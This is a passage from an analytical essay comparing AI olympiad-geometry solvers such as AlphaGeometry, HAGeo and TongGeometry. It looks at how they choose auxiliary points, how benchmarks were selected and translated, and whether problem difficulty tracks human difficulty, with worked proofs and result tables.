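HAGeo's success does not seem to come from its engine alone. Without added points, the engine solves only 15 problems in IMO-AG-30, one more than AlphaGeometry 1's engine. It is slightly stronger because it can reason about lines and circles directly and can prove that two differently defined points are the same. Duan and colleagues report that it is also faster, averaging 1.75 seconds on IMO-AG-30, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry 1's engine on the same machine.

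The number of attempts doesn't explain the gain. AlphaGeometry 1's full search can run its engine more than 50 times as often as HAGeo does. Its reduced search, with eight figures per round, solved 21 problems and could run the engine at most 3,872 times, close to HAGeo's 4,096. Adding random points solved 24 with the newer engine and about the same number of runs.

That doesn't mean random choice is better than AlphaGeometry 1's language model. Given the same points, HAGeo's engine can make deductions that AlphaGeometry 1's can't, and each of HAGeo's attempts can add six points before the engine runs. A fair comparison would require connecting the language model to HAGeo's engine and giving both methods the same number of attempts.

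The comparison between random points and HAGeo's preferred points is much cleaner, because both use the same engine. Duan and colleagues also ran it on a larger set of 409 olympiad problems, of which the engine alone solves 103:

| Attempts per problem | Solved with random points | Solved with HAGeo's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 204 | 263 |
| 8,192 | 218 | 287 |

Making four times as many random attempts solved only 14 more problems, while choosing points better solved 59 more with no extra attempts. The engine's speed therefore can't explain the gain from preferring coincidences. This preference matters most on harder problems. Among the 65 problems that users of an olympiad app rated at least 5 on a seven-point difficulty scale, random points solved three and HAGeo solved nine, each with 8,192 attempts.

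AlphaGeometry 1 solved 177 of the 409 problems in a reduced search. Each engine run had a 60-second limit, far less than the average time Chervonyi and colleagues measured for AlphaGeometry 1's engine on hard IMO problems. Its language model may therefore have made some good suggestions that the engine had no time to use.

In their survey *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) observe that systems like AlphaGeometry typically depend on a specialised engine and large amounts of synthetic data. HAGeo still needs the engine but does not need the synthetic data. The results on both test sets suggest that a strong engine makes it easier to choose useful points, because more of the possible points lead to a proof.

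### Guidance from olympiad problems

TongGeometry, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, is almost the opposite of a random search. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe using statistics from 196 olympiad problems to guide the program as it built its training figures. The program also saved promising figures, including configurations olympiad coaches already knew and used, and returned to them later. AlphaGeometry's developers avoided this kind of guidance, partly so that test problems couldn't leak into the training data.

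The search used 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, about as much computing as AlphaGeometry 1's data required. It produced 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary constructions. The journal version, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), gives the same figure. About 61% of the theorems are symmetric, whereas most of AlphaGeometry 1's are not. Zhang and colleagues also submitted ten problems to competitions, from a batch that two experienced contestants had examined by hand. A Beijing contest used one, and the organisers of an American contest shortlisted two.

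To solve problems, TongGeometry uses two language models trained on these theorems. The first suggests constructions and the second estimates how many steps remain before a proof. The engine alone solves 18 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. Adding the first model raises this to 28, and adding the second raises it to 30. Each problem took at most 38 minutes on a machine with 32 cores and one graphics card.

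The second model estimates whether a partly built figure is getting closer to a solution, which AlphaGeometry 1's search did not do. Contestants judge this all the time. In TongGeometry, the estimate helped with the two problems that Zhang and colleagues consider the hardest in the set, Problem 6 of IMO 2000 and Problem 6 of IMO 2008. But HAGeo also solved the 2008 problem, using two perpendiculars and no such estimate.

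On the 2024 problem, TongGeometry added T, the same point used in the official solution and the human solutions described earlier. It found two proofs. In one, it extends segment AI beyond I to twice its length and proves that the new endpoint, T, lies on both tangents. In the other, it defines T as the intersection of the tangents and proves that I is the midpoint of AT. A contestant could easily have written either proof, and David's group had both ideas.

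TongGeometry, trained largely on symmetric theorems, thus added T, which preserves the symmetry of the problem, while AlphaGeometry2, trained on random figures, added E, which doesn't. We would expect this if the training data influenced the choice. But TongGeometry also has a different engine, and T may be easier to use with that engine. One problem can't separate the two explanations. Counting how often each program adds symmetric points or pairs across 50 symmetric problems would be a much better test.

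Zhang and colleagues also report that TongGeometry solved 183 of 225 other olympiad problems, compared with 102 for AlphaGeometry 1. None of these problems appeared in the training data, but they come from the same pool as the 196 that guided the search. The comparison therefore favours TongGeometry, which had learned from figures shaped to resemble them. A system that people steer towards olympiad figures in this way may well learn to make human-like choices, even if it never sees a human proof.

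### Models trained on human mathematics

If a model can learn how to choose points from people's mathematical writing, a model trained on a lot of it should have an advantage. Chervonyi and colleagues tested this while developing AlphaGeometry2. They started with a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that had already been trained on public mathematics datasets, then trained it further on their synthetic theorems. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the synthetic theorems alone.

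The first model had been trained on mathematics in ordinary language, so the researchers translated the formal notation in the new training data into simple English phrases, such as "Construct points d e f g such that a d g are collinear". They had first checked that a model trained from scratch on the English version did as well on IMO problems as one trained on the formal version.

The model already trained on human mathematics predicted the synthetic proofs better at first. Its advantage disappeared after both models had processed about 200 billion tokens (small pieces of text). This fits their similar scores on IMO-AG-50.

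Chervonyi and colleagues add that the models produced "slightly different" auxiliary points and that combining them helped the search. They don't describe the differences, so we can't tell whether the first model's points were more like a contestant's. Two models trained from scratch with different random starting values would also produce some different points, so the experiment would need that comparison to show that human mathematics caused the difference. The long training on synthetic theorems may also have overwritten most of what the first model had learned before it.

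Tests of general language models from 2024 are less useful here because they usually required a complete proof. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, solved none of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 and often invented intermediate results. When asked to prove a well-known theorem, they tended to quote it instead. A model could suggest an excellent point and still fail such a test. The experiment in which GPT-4 only suggested points avoided this problem, but all of these models are now out of date.

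More recent work gives a language model a larger role in solving the problem. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the continued dominance of specialised systems such as AlphaGeometry2 to "weak heuristics for auxiliary constructions". Their system, InternGeometry, repeatedly proposes both statements to prove and points to add. Contestants similarly guess a useful intermediate fact, then look for a construction that would prove it. If a program states the intermediate fact before adding a point, its record can help show why the point was added, which AlphaGeometry's finished proofs leave out.

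## How the choice and translation of problems shape the comparison

People chose the problems used to test AlphaGeometry and competing systems, and translated them into a formal language. Both steps can introduce human ideas about a solution before any program adds an auxiliary point.

### Problems with a known solution

Every IMO proposal comes with a solution, and the jury needs problems that some contestants can finish in an exam, so a true statement with no reasonably short proof won't be chosen. Juries seem to judge difficulty well, since the average contestant scores 15.2 out of 30 on the problems in IMO-AG-30, according to *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*.

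Anyone looking for an auxiliary point in an olympiad figure knows from the start that a fairly short solution exists. If they get stuck on an ordinary angle chase, one or two good points may well be enough to finish it. A geometer who has only noticed a pattern in a figure has no such assurance. Sinha and colleagues, citing an essay by Gowers, observe that mathematicians in general concentrate on statements that are "interesting, meaningful, and tractable".

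This probably helps explain why adding random points works so well. Adding up to six random constructions at a time could hardly solve 24 of 30 problems unless many of the figures had useful points that were easy to construct. Problem setters sometimes create such points, as Chen did when he built a figure with extra points and left them out of the statement.

It is reasonable to expect a good auxiliary point in an olympiad figure, but the way problems are selected guarantees only a short solution of some kind. The 2024 problem can be solved with a half-angle formula and no added point, and the seventh geometry problem on the 2009 shortlist apparently had only computational solutions before AlphaGeometry2's.

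### What the language leaves out

For AlphaGeometry 1, Trinh and colleagues set aside combinatorial geometry, which includes problems about arrangements of any number of points. They could translate 75% of the remaining IMO geometry problems, as *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* reports, and these became IMO-AG-30. Chervonyi and colleagues later counted every geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, including the ones set aside. There are 45, which became 50 test items because some had to be split in two. By this count, the first program's language covers 66% and the second's 88%:

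| Out of 50 | AlphaGeometry 1 | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| The language can express | 33 | 44 |
| Solved | 27 | 42 |
| Expressible but unsolved | 6 | 2 |

AlphaGeometry2 solved 15 more problems than AlphaGeometry 1. The earlier system had failed on only six problems that it could express, so at least nine of the new solutions are to problems that its language couldn't describe. Much of the rise from 54% to 84% therefore depends on a larger language, and doesn't by itself show that the newer program chooses points better.

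The new language handles sums of lengths or angles, moving points, and questions that ask for a value. It still excludes inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations and problems about an arbitrary number of points. It leaves out four of the 14 geometry problems that came last in their day's paper, the position usually reserved for the hardest, and two of the other 31. The translation therefore removes a larger share of the hard problems than of the easier ones.

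It also removes some typical human constructions. Problem 1 of IMO 2006 concerns a point P inside triangle ABC with ∠PBA + ∠PCA = ∠PBC + ∠PCB. If I is the incentre, the task is to prove that AP ≥ AI, with equality only when P = I. A contestant can add M, the midpoint of the arc BC that doesn't contain A:

1. The four angles in the condition add up to ∠B + ∠C, so ∠PBC + ∠PCB is half of that. This makes ∠BPC equal to ∠BIC, and P lies on the circle through B, I and C.
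2. M is the centre of that circle, so MP = MI.
3. The path from A to M through P is at least as long as the straight line AM, which passes through I. So AP + PM ≥ AI + IM, and therefore AP ≥ AI.
4. Equality requires P to lie on AM, and the only such point inside the triangle and on the circle is I.

M is a familiar and well-motivated point that AlphaGeometry can construct, but the program can't attempt the problem because its language can't express the inequality as a goal.

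### Turning a description into a drawing

AlphaGeometry 1 needs a problem written as drawing instructions. The translator places the points one at a time, and each new point can satisfy at most two conditions, such as lying on a given line and a given circle. Many contest problems aren't written this way. In the 2013 problem, for example, the triangle determines the centre O₁ of the circle through the three touching points, but the statement also requires O₁ to lie on the circumcircle. Someone drawing the figure step by step has to find a triangle that meets this condition. AlphaGeometry2 accepts such problems and searches for suitable coordinates numerically, which worked for 43 of the 44 problems its language can express.

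Chervonyi and colleagues write that translating a problem into formal language often means reformulating it, and that doing this automatically requires background knowledge and problem-solving skill. They gave Gemini several dozen hand-made example translations, asked it for five versions of each problem and then had it combine them. It translated 33 of the 44 problems. Duan and colleagues started from more than 2,000 contest problems and found that only about half could be turned into drawing instructions. GPT-4o produced a version that passed a numerical check for less than 20%, and people had to revise the rest.

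The translated problem can contain points that the contest problem does not name. Problem 6 of IMO 2008 is about a quadrilateral, the incircles of the two triangles formed by a diagonal, and a third circle tangent to the lines of all four sides. It asks for a proof that the outer common tangents of the incircles meet on the third circle, and the only points it names are the quadrilateral's four corners.

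Duan and colleagues print a version that follows AlphaGeometry's translation and begins with that other circle. It names the circle's centre and the four touching points, then draws tangents to form the quadrilateral. It also names both incentres, the two points where the incircles touch the diagonal, and the four points where the common tangents touch the incircles. This gives 13 points besides the corners and the point where the tangents meet. HAGeo's solution adds two more, but a contestant who used any of the 13 would also be adding to the figure.

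Not all of this is an unfair advantage. Most quadrilaterals have no circle touching the lines of all four sides, so a contestant who wants an accurate drawing may also start with the circle. The centres are also there partly because of how the language describes circles. To make their own problems comparable, Duan and colleagues added a circumcentre wherever AlphaGeometry's version would include one. Still, counting only the points a program adds understates how much its finished figure differs from the one in the contest statement.

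A translation can give the engine facts as well as points. Sicca and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry 1's instruction for drawing an isosceles triangle supplies both the equal sides and the equal base angles. Using this instruction to enter the isosceles triangle theorem would give the program the conclusion as an assumption. Sicca and colleagues added a version that supplies only the equal sides, so the engine has to prove that the base angles are equal.

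A translator with insight into a problem could give away even more. In the 2014 problem, the two awkward angle conditions mean that the centres of two circles lie on AB and AD. A translator who entered the conditions that way would have done the first step of the solution. AlphaGeometry2 doesn't need this restatement because its language can express linear equations between angles directly.

### An unused condition in a 2004 problem

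Translation can also lose part of a problem. In Problem 1 of IMO 2004, ABC is an acute triangle with AB and AC unequal. The circle with diameter BC meets AB at M and AC at N, and O is the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The task is to prove that the circles BMR and CNR have a common point on the side BC.

The translated version calls the second meeting point of these circles P and asks only for a proof that P, B and C lie on one line. A short argument shows why AlphaGeometry 1's proof doesn't need O to be the midpoint of BC:

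1. O is equally far from M and N, so the bisector of angle MON is the perpendicular bisector of MN.
2. By the phantom-point result from the section on human solvers, applied to triangle AMN, the bisector of angle A meets that line on the circle AMN. So A, M, R and N lie on one circle.
3. When the points are in the usual arrangement, the circle BMR gives ∠BPR = ∠AMR, and the circle CNR gives ∠CPR = ∠ANR. The angles at M and N add up to 180°, so B, P and C lie on one line.

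The proof uses only OM = ON, which many other positions of O also satisfy. But the original question depends on O being the midpoint of BC, because B, C, M and N then lie on one circle, so ∠ANM = ∠B. The circle through A, M, R and N then gives ∠ARM = ∠B. If AR meets BC at P′, then B, M, R and P′ lie on one circle, and by the same argument so do C, N, R and P′. So P is P′, the point between B and C where the bisector of angle A crosses BC.

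Without the midpoint, P can lie outside side BC. For example, if A = (0, 0), B = (36, 0), C = (0, 108), M = (1, 0), N = (0, 3) and O = (18.5, 7.5), then R = (2, 2) and P = (37, −3), which is on line BC but beyond B.

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The program's generalisation is real but modest. Step 3 is Miquel's theorem, a standard result about three circles, so a contestant who knew it could also notice that the midpoint was unnecessary. A contestant would still need the midpoint condition, or another argument, to show that P lies on the side.

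### Shortlist problems and textbook theorems

Chervonyi and colleagues chose 30 hard problems from the 2002 to 2022 IMO shortlists, excluding any that were used in the contest. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of them.

AlphaGeometry2's score of 20 out of 30 on this test is well below its 42 out of 44 on the IMO problems it can express, but many of those 44 are easy. Only ten came last in their day's paper, and AlphaGeometry2 solved eight of them. The difference between eight out of ten and 20 out of 30 could easily be due to chance or slightly harder problems. As with the IMO problems, experts nominated the problems in this test, and the translators chose ones that fit the language.

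AlphaGeometry 1 solved 98.7% of the set of 231 problems, which includes Morley's theorem, where dividing each angle of any triangle into three equal parts produces an equilateral triangle. Sicca and colleagues consider this larger set more representative than IMO-AG-30 and point out that the language model's lead over the hand-written rules shrinks from about 23 percentage points to 6.5. However, the rules left only 18 of the 231 problems unsolved, and AlphaGeometry 1 solved 15 more than the rules did. On IMO-AG-30, the rules left 12 unsolved and AlphaGeometry 1 solved seven more. The lead may be smaller just because the larger set is easier.

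The larger set has other weaknesses. Sicca and colleagues note that its collection method is undocumented. The problems came with the geometry software whose language AlphaGeometry adapted, so they probably suited it from the start. Nearly 20 problems from the software's collection also appeared in AlphaGeometry 1's training data. This overlap may not have changed the ranking, since the hand-written rules may solve the same problems, but it makes the 98.7% weaker evidence of performance on new problems.

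### Solving problems without adding points

Wu's method, which translates geometry into polynomial equations, avoids auxiliary constructions altogether. The altitude theorem shows the idea. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0), A at (u, v) and H at (x, y). The two given right angles become two equations:

- BH is perpendicular to AC, so x(u − c) + yv = 0.
- CH is perpendicular to AB, so (x − c)u + yv = 0.

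Subtracting the first equation from the second gives c(x − u) = 0, so AH is perpendicular to BC. AlphaGeometry 1 needed one added point for this theorem. Wu's method carries out such eliminations systematically on much larger systems, whose equations can contain squares and products of several unknowns.

Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with solving ten of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. Sinha and colleagues reran it on a laptop and solved 15, although their software couldn't express four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each, and the other took three minutes. When the method failed on a problem, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

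AlphaGeometry 1 had failed to solve two of the 15 problems that Wu's method solved, Problem 3 of IMO 2021 and half of Problem 1 of IMO 2008. Together, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry 1 solved 27 problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry 1's engine without the language model solved 21, seven more than the engine alone. AlphaGeometry 1 solved five of those seven by adding points. Wu's method solved the same five by algebra without added points, so the need for a construction came from how the engine proves things.

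Sinha and colleagues argue that resemblance to human reasoning and generality of intelligence are separate qualities. Their results support this for geometry, where Wu's method, which contestants would never carry out by hand, solves 15 problems, half of the test set. It does so without choosing any points, so a high score is limited evidence of naturalness.

### Whether the same problems are hard for both

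The idea that problems hard for people are also hard for AlphaGeometry 1 is based mainly on three problems: Problem 6 of IMO 2000, Problem 3 of IMO 2015 and Problem 6 of IMO 2019. Of the problems it solved, these had the lowest human scores and the longest proofs. Among the easier ones, human scores and proof length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

Three problems are a very small sample, and the comparison leaves out the problems the program failed to solve, since they have no proof to measure. One of the unsolved problems was half of the first problem of 2008. The first problem is usually among the easiest in the contest, but the engine lacked some simple facts about circles. Human scores are also an imperfect measure, because a contestant who spends too long on the earlier problems may have little time for the last one.

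The problem set collected by Duan and colleagues offers a better comparison. Its 409 problems have an average human difficulty rating of 3.47 out of 7, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. In IMO-AG-30, 21 of the 30 problems are rated below 3, so most results on that set concern relatively easy olympiad problems. The next table gives the share of the 409 problems solved at each level. The first two methods use Duan and colleagues' engine, and the random method had 2,048 attempts per problem.

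| Human rating | Number of problems | Engine alone | Random points | AlphaGeometry 1, reduced search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to below 3 | 161 | 47% | 79% | 73% |
| 3 to below 4 | 112 | 18% | 55% | 39% |
| 4 to below 5 | 71 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 to below 6 | 43 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AlphaGeometry 1 does worse as the human difficulty rating rises, but so do the other two methods, the engine alone and random choice. The engine alone has no learned component and adds no points, and random choice uses no information about which problems are hard. Their results still fall because hard problems tend to need longer arguments or particular combinations of points, which are obstacles for almost any solver.

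AlphaGeometry 1's training gives no special reason to expect it to model how hard problems are for humans. Its language model was not trained on contestants' scores, and the scores it assigns to text during a search measure how likely that text is. TongGeometry's second language model comes closer to modelling difficulty because it estimates how many steps remain, but it counts the steps TongGeometry's own engine would need.

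Comparing problems with similar numbers of points and similar proof lengths would give better evidence. If the language model gave lower probabilities to useful constructions on the problems where contestants did badly, it would share some of their difficulty in finding the auxiliary point. Even then, the reason might just be that the point is unusual, and not that the model represents anything about people.
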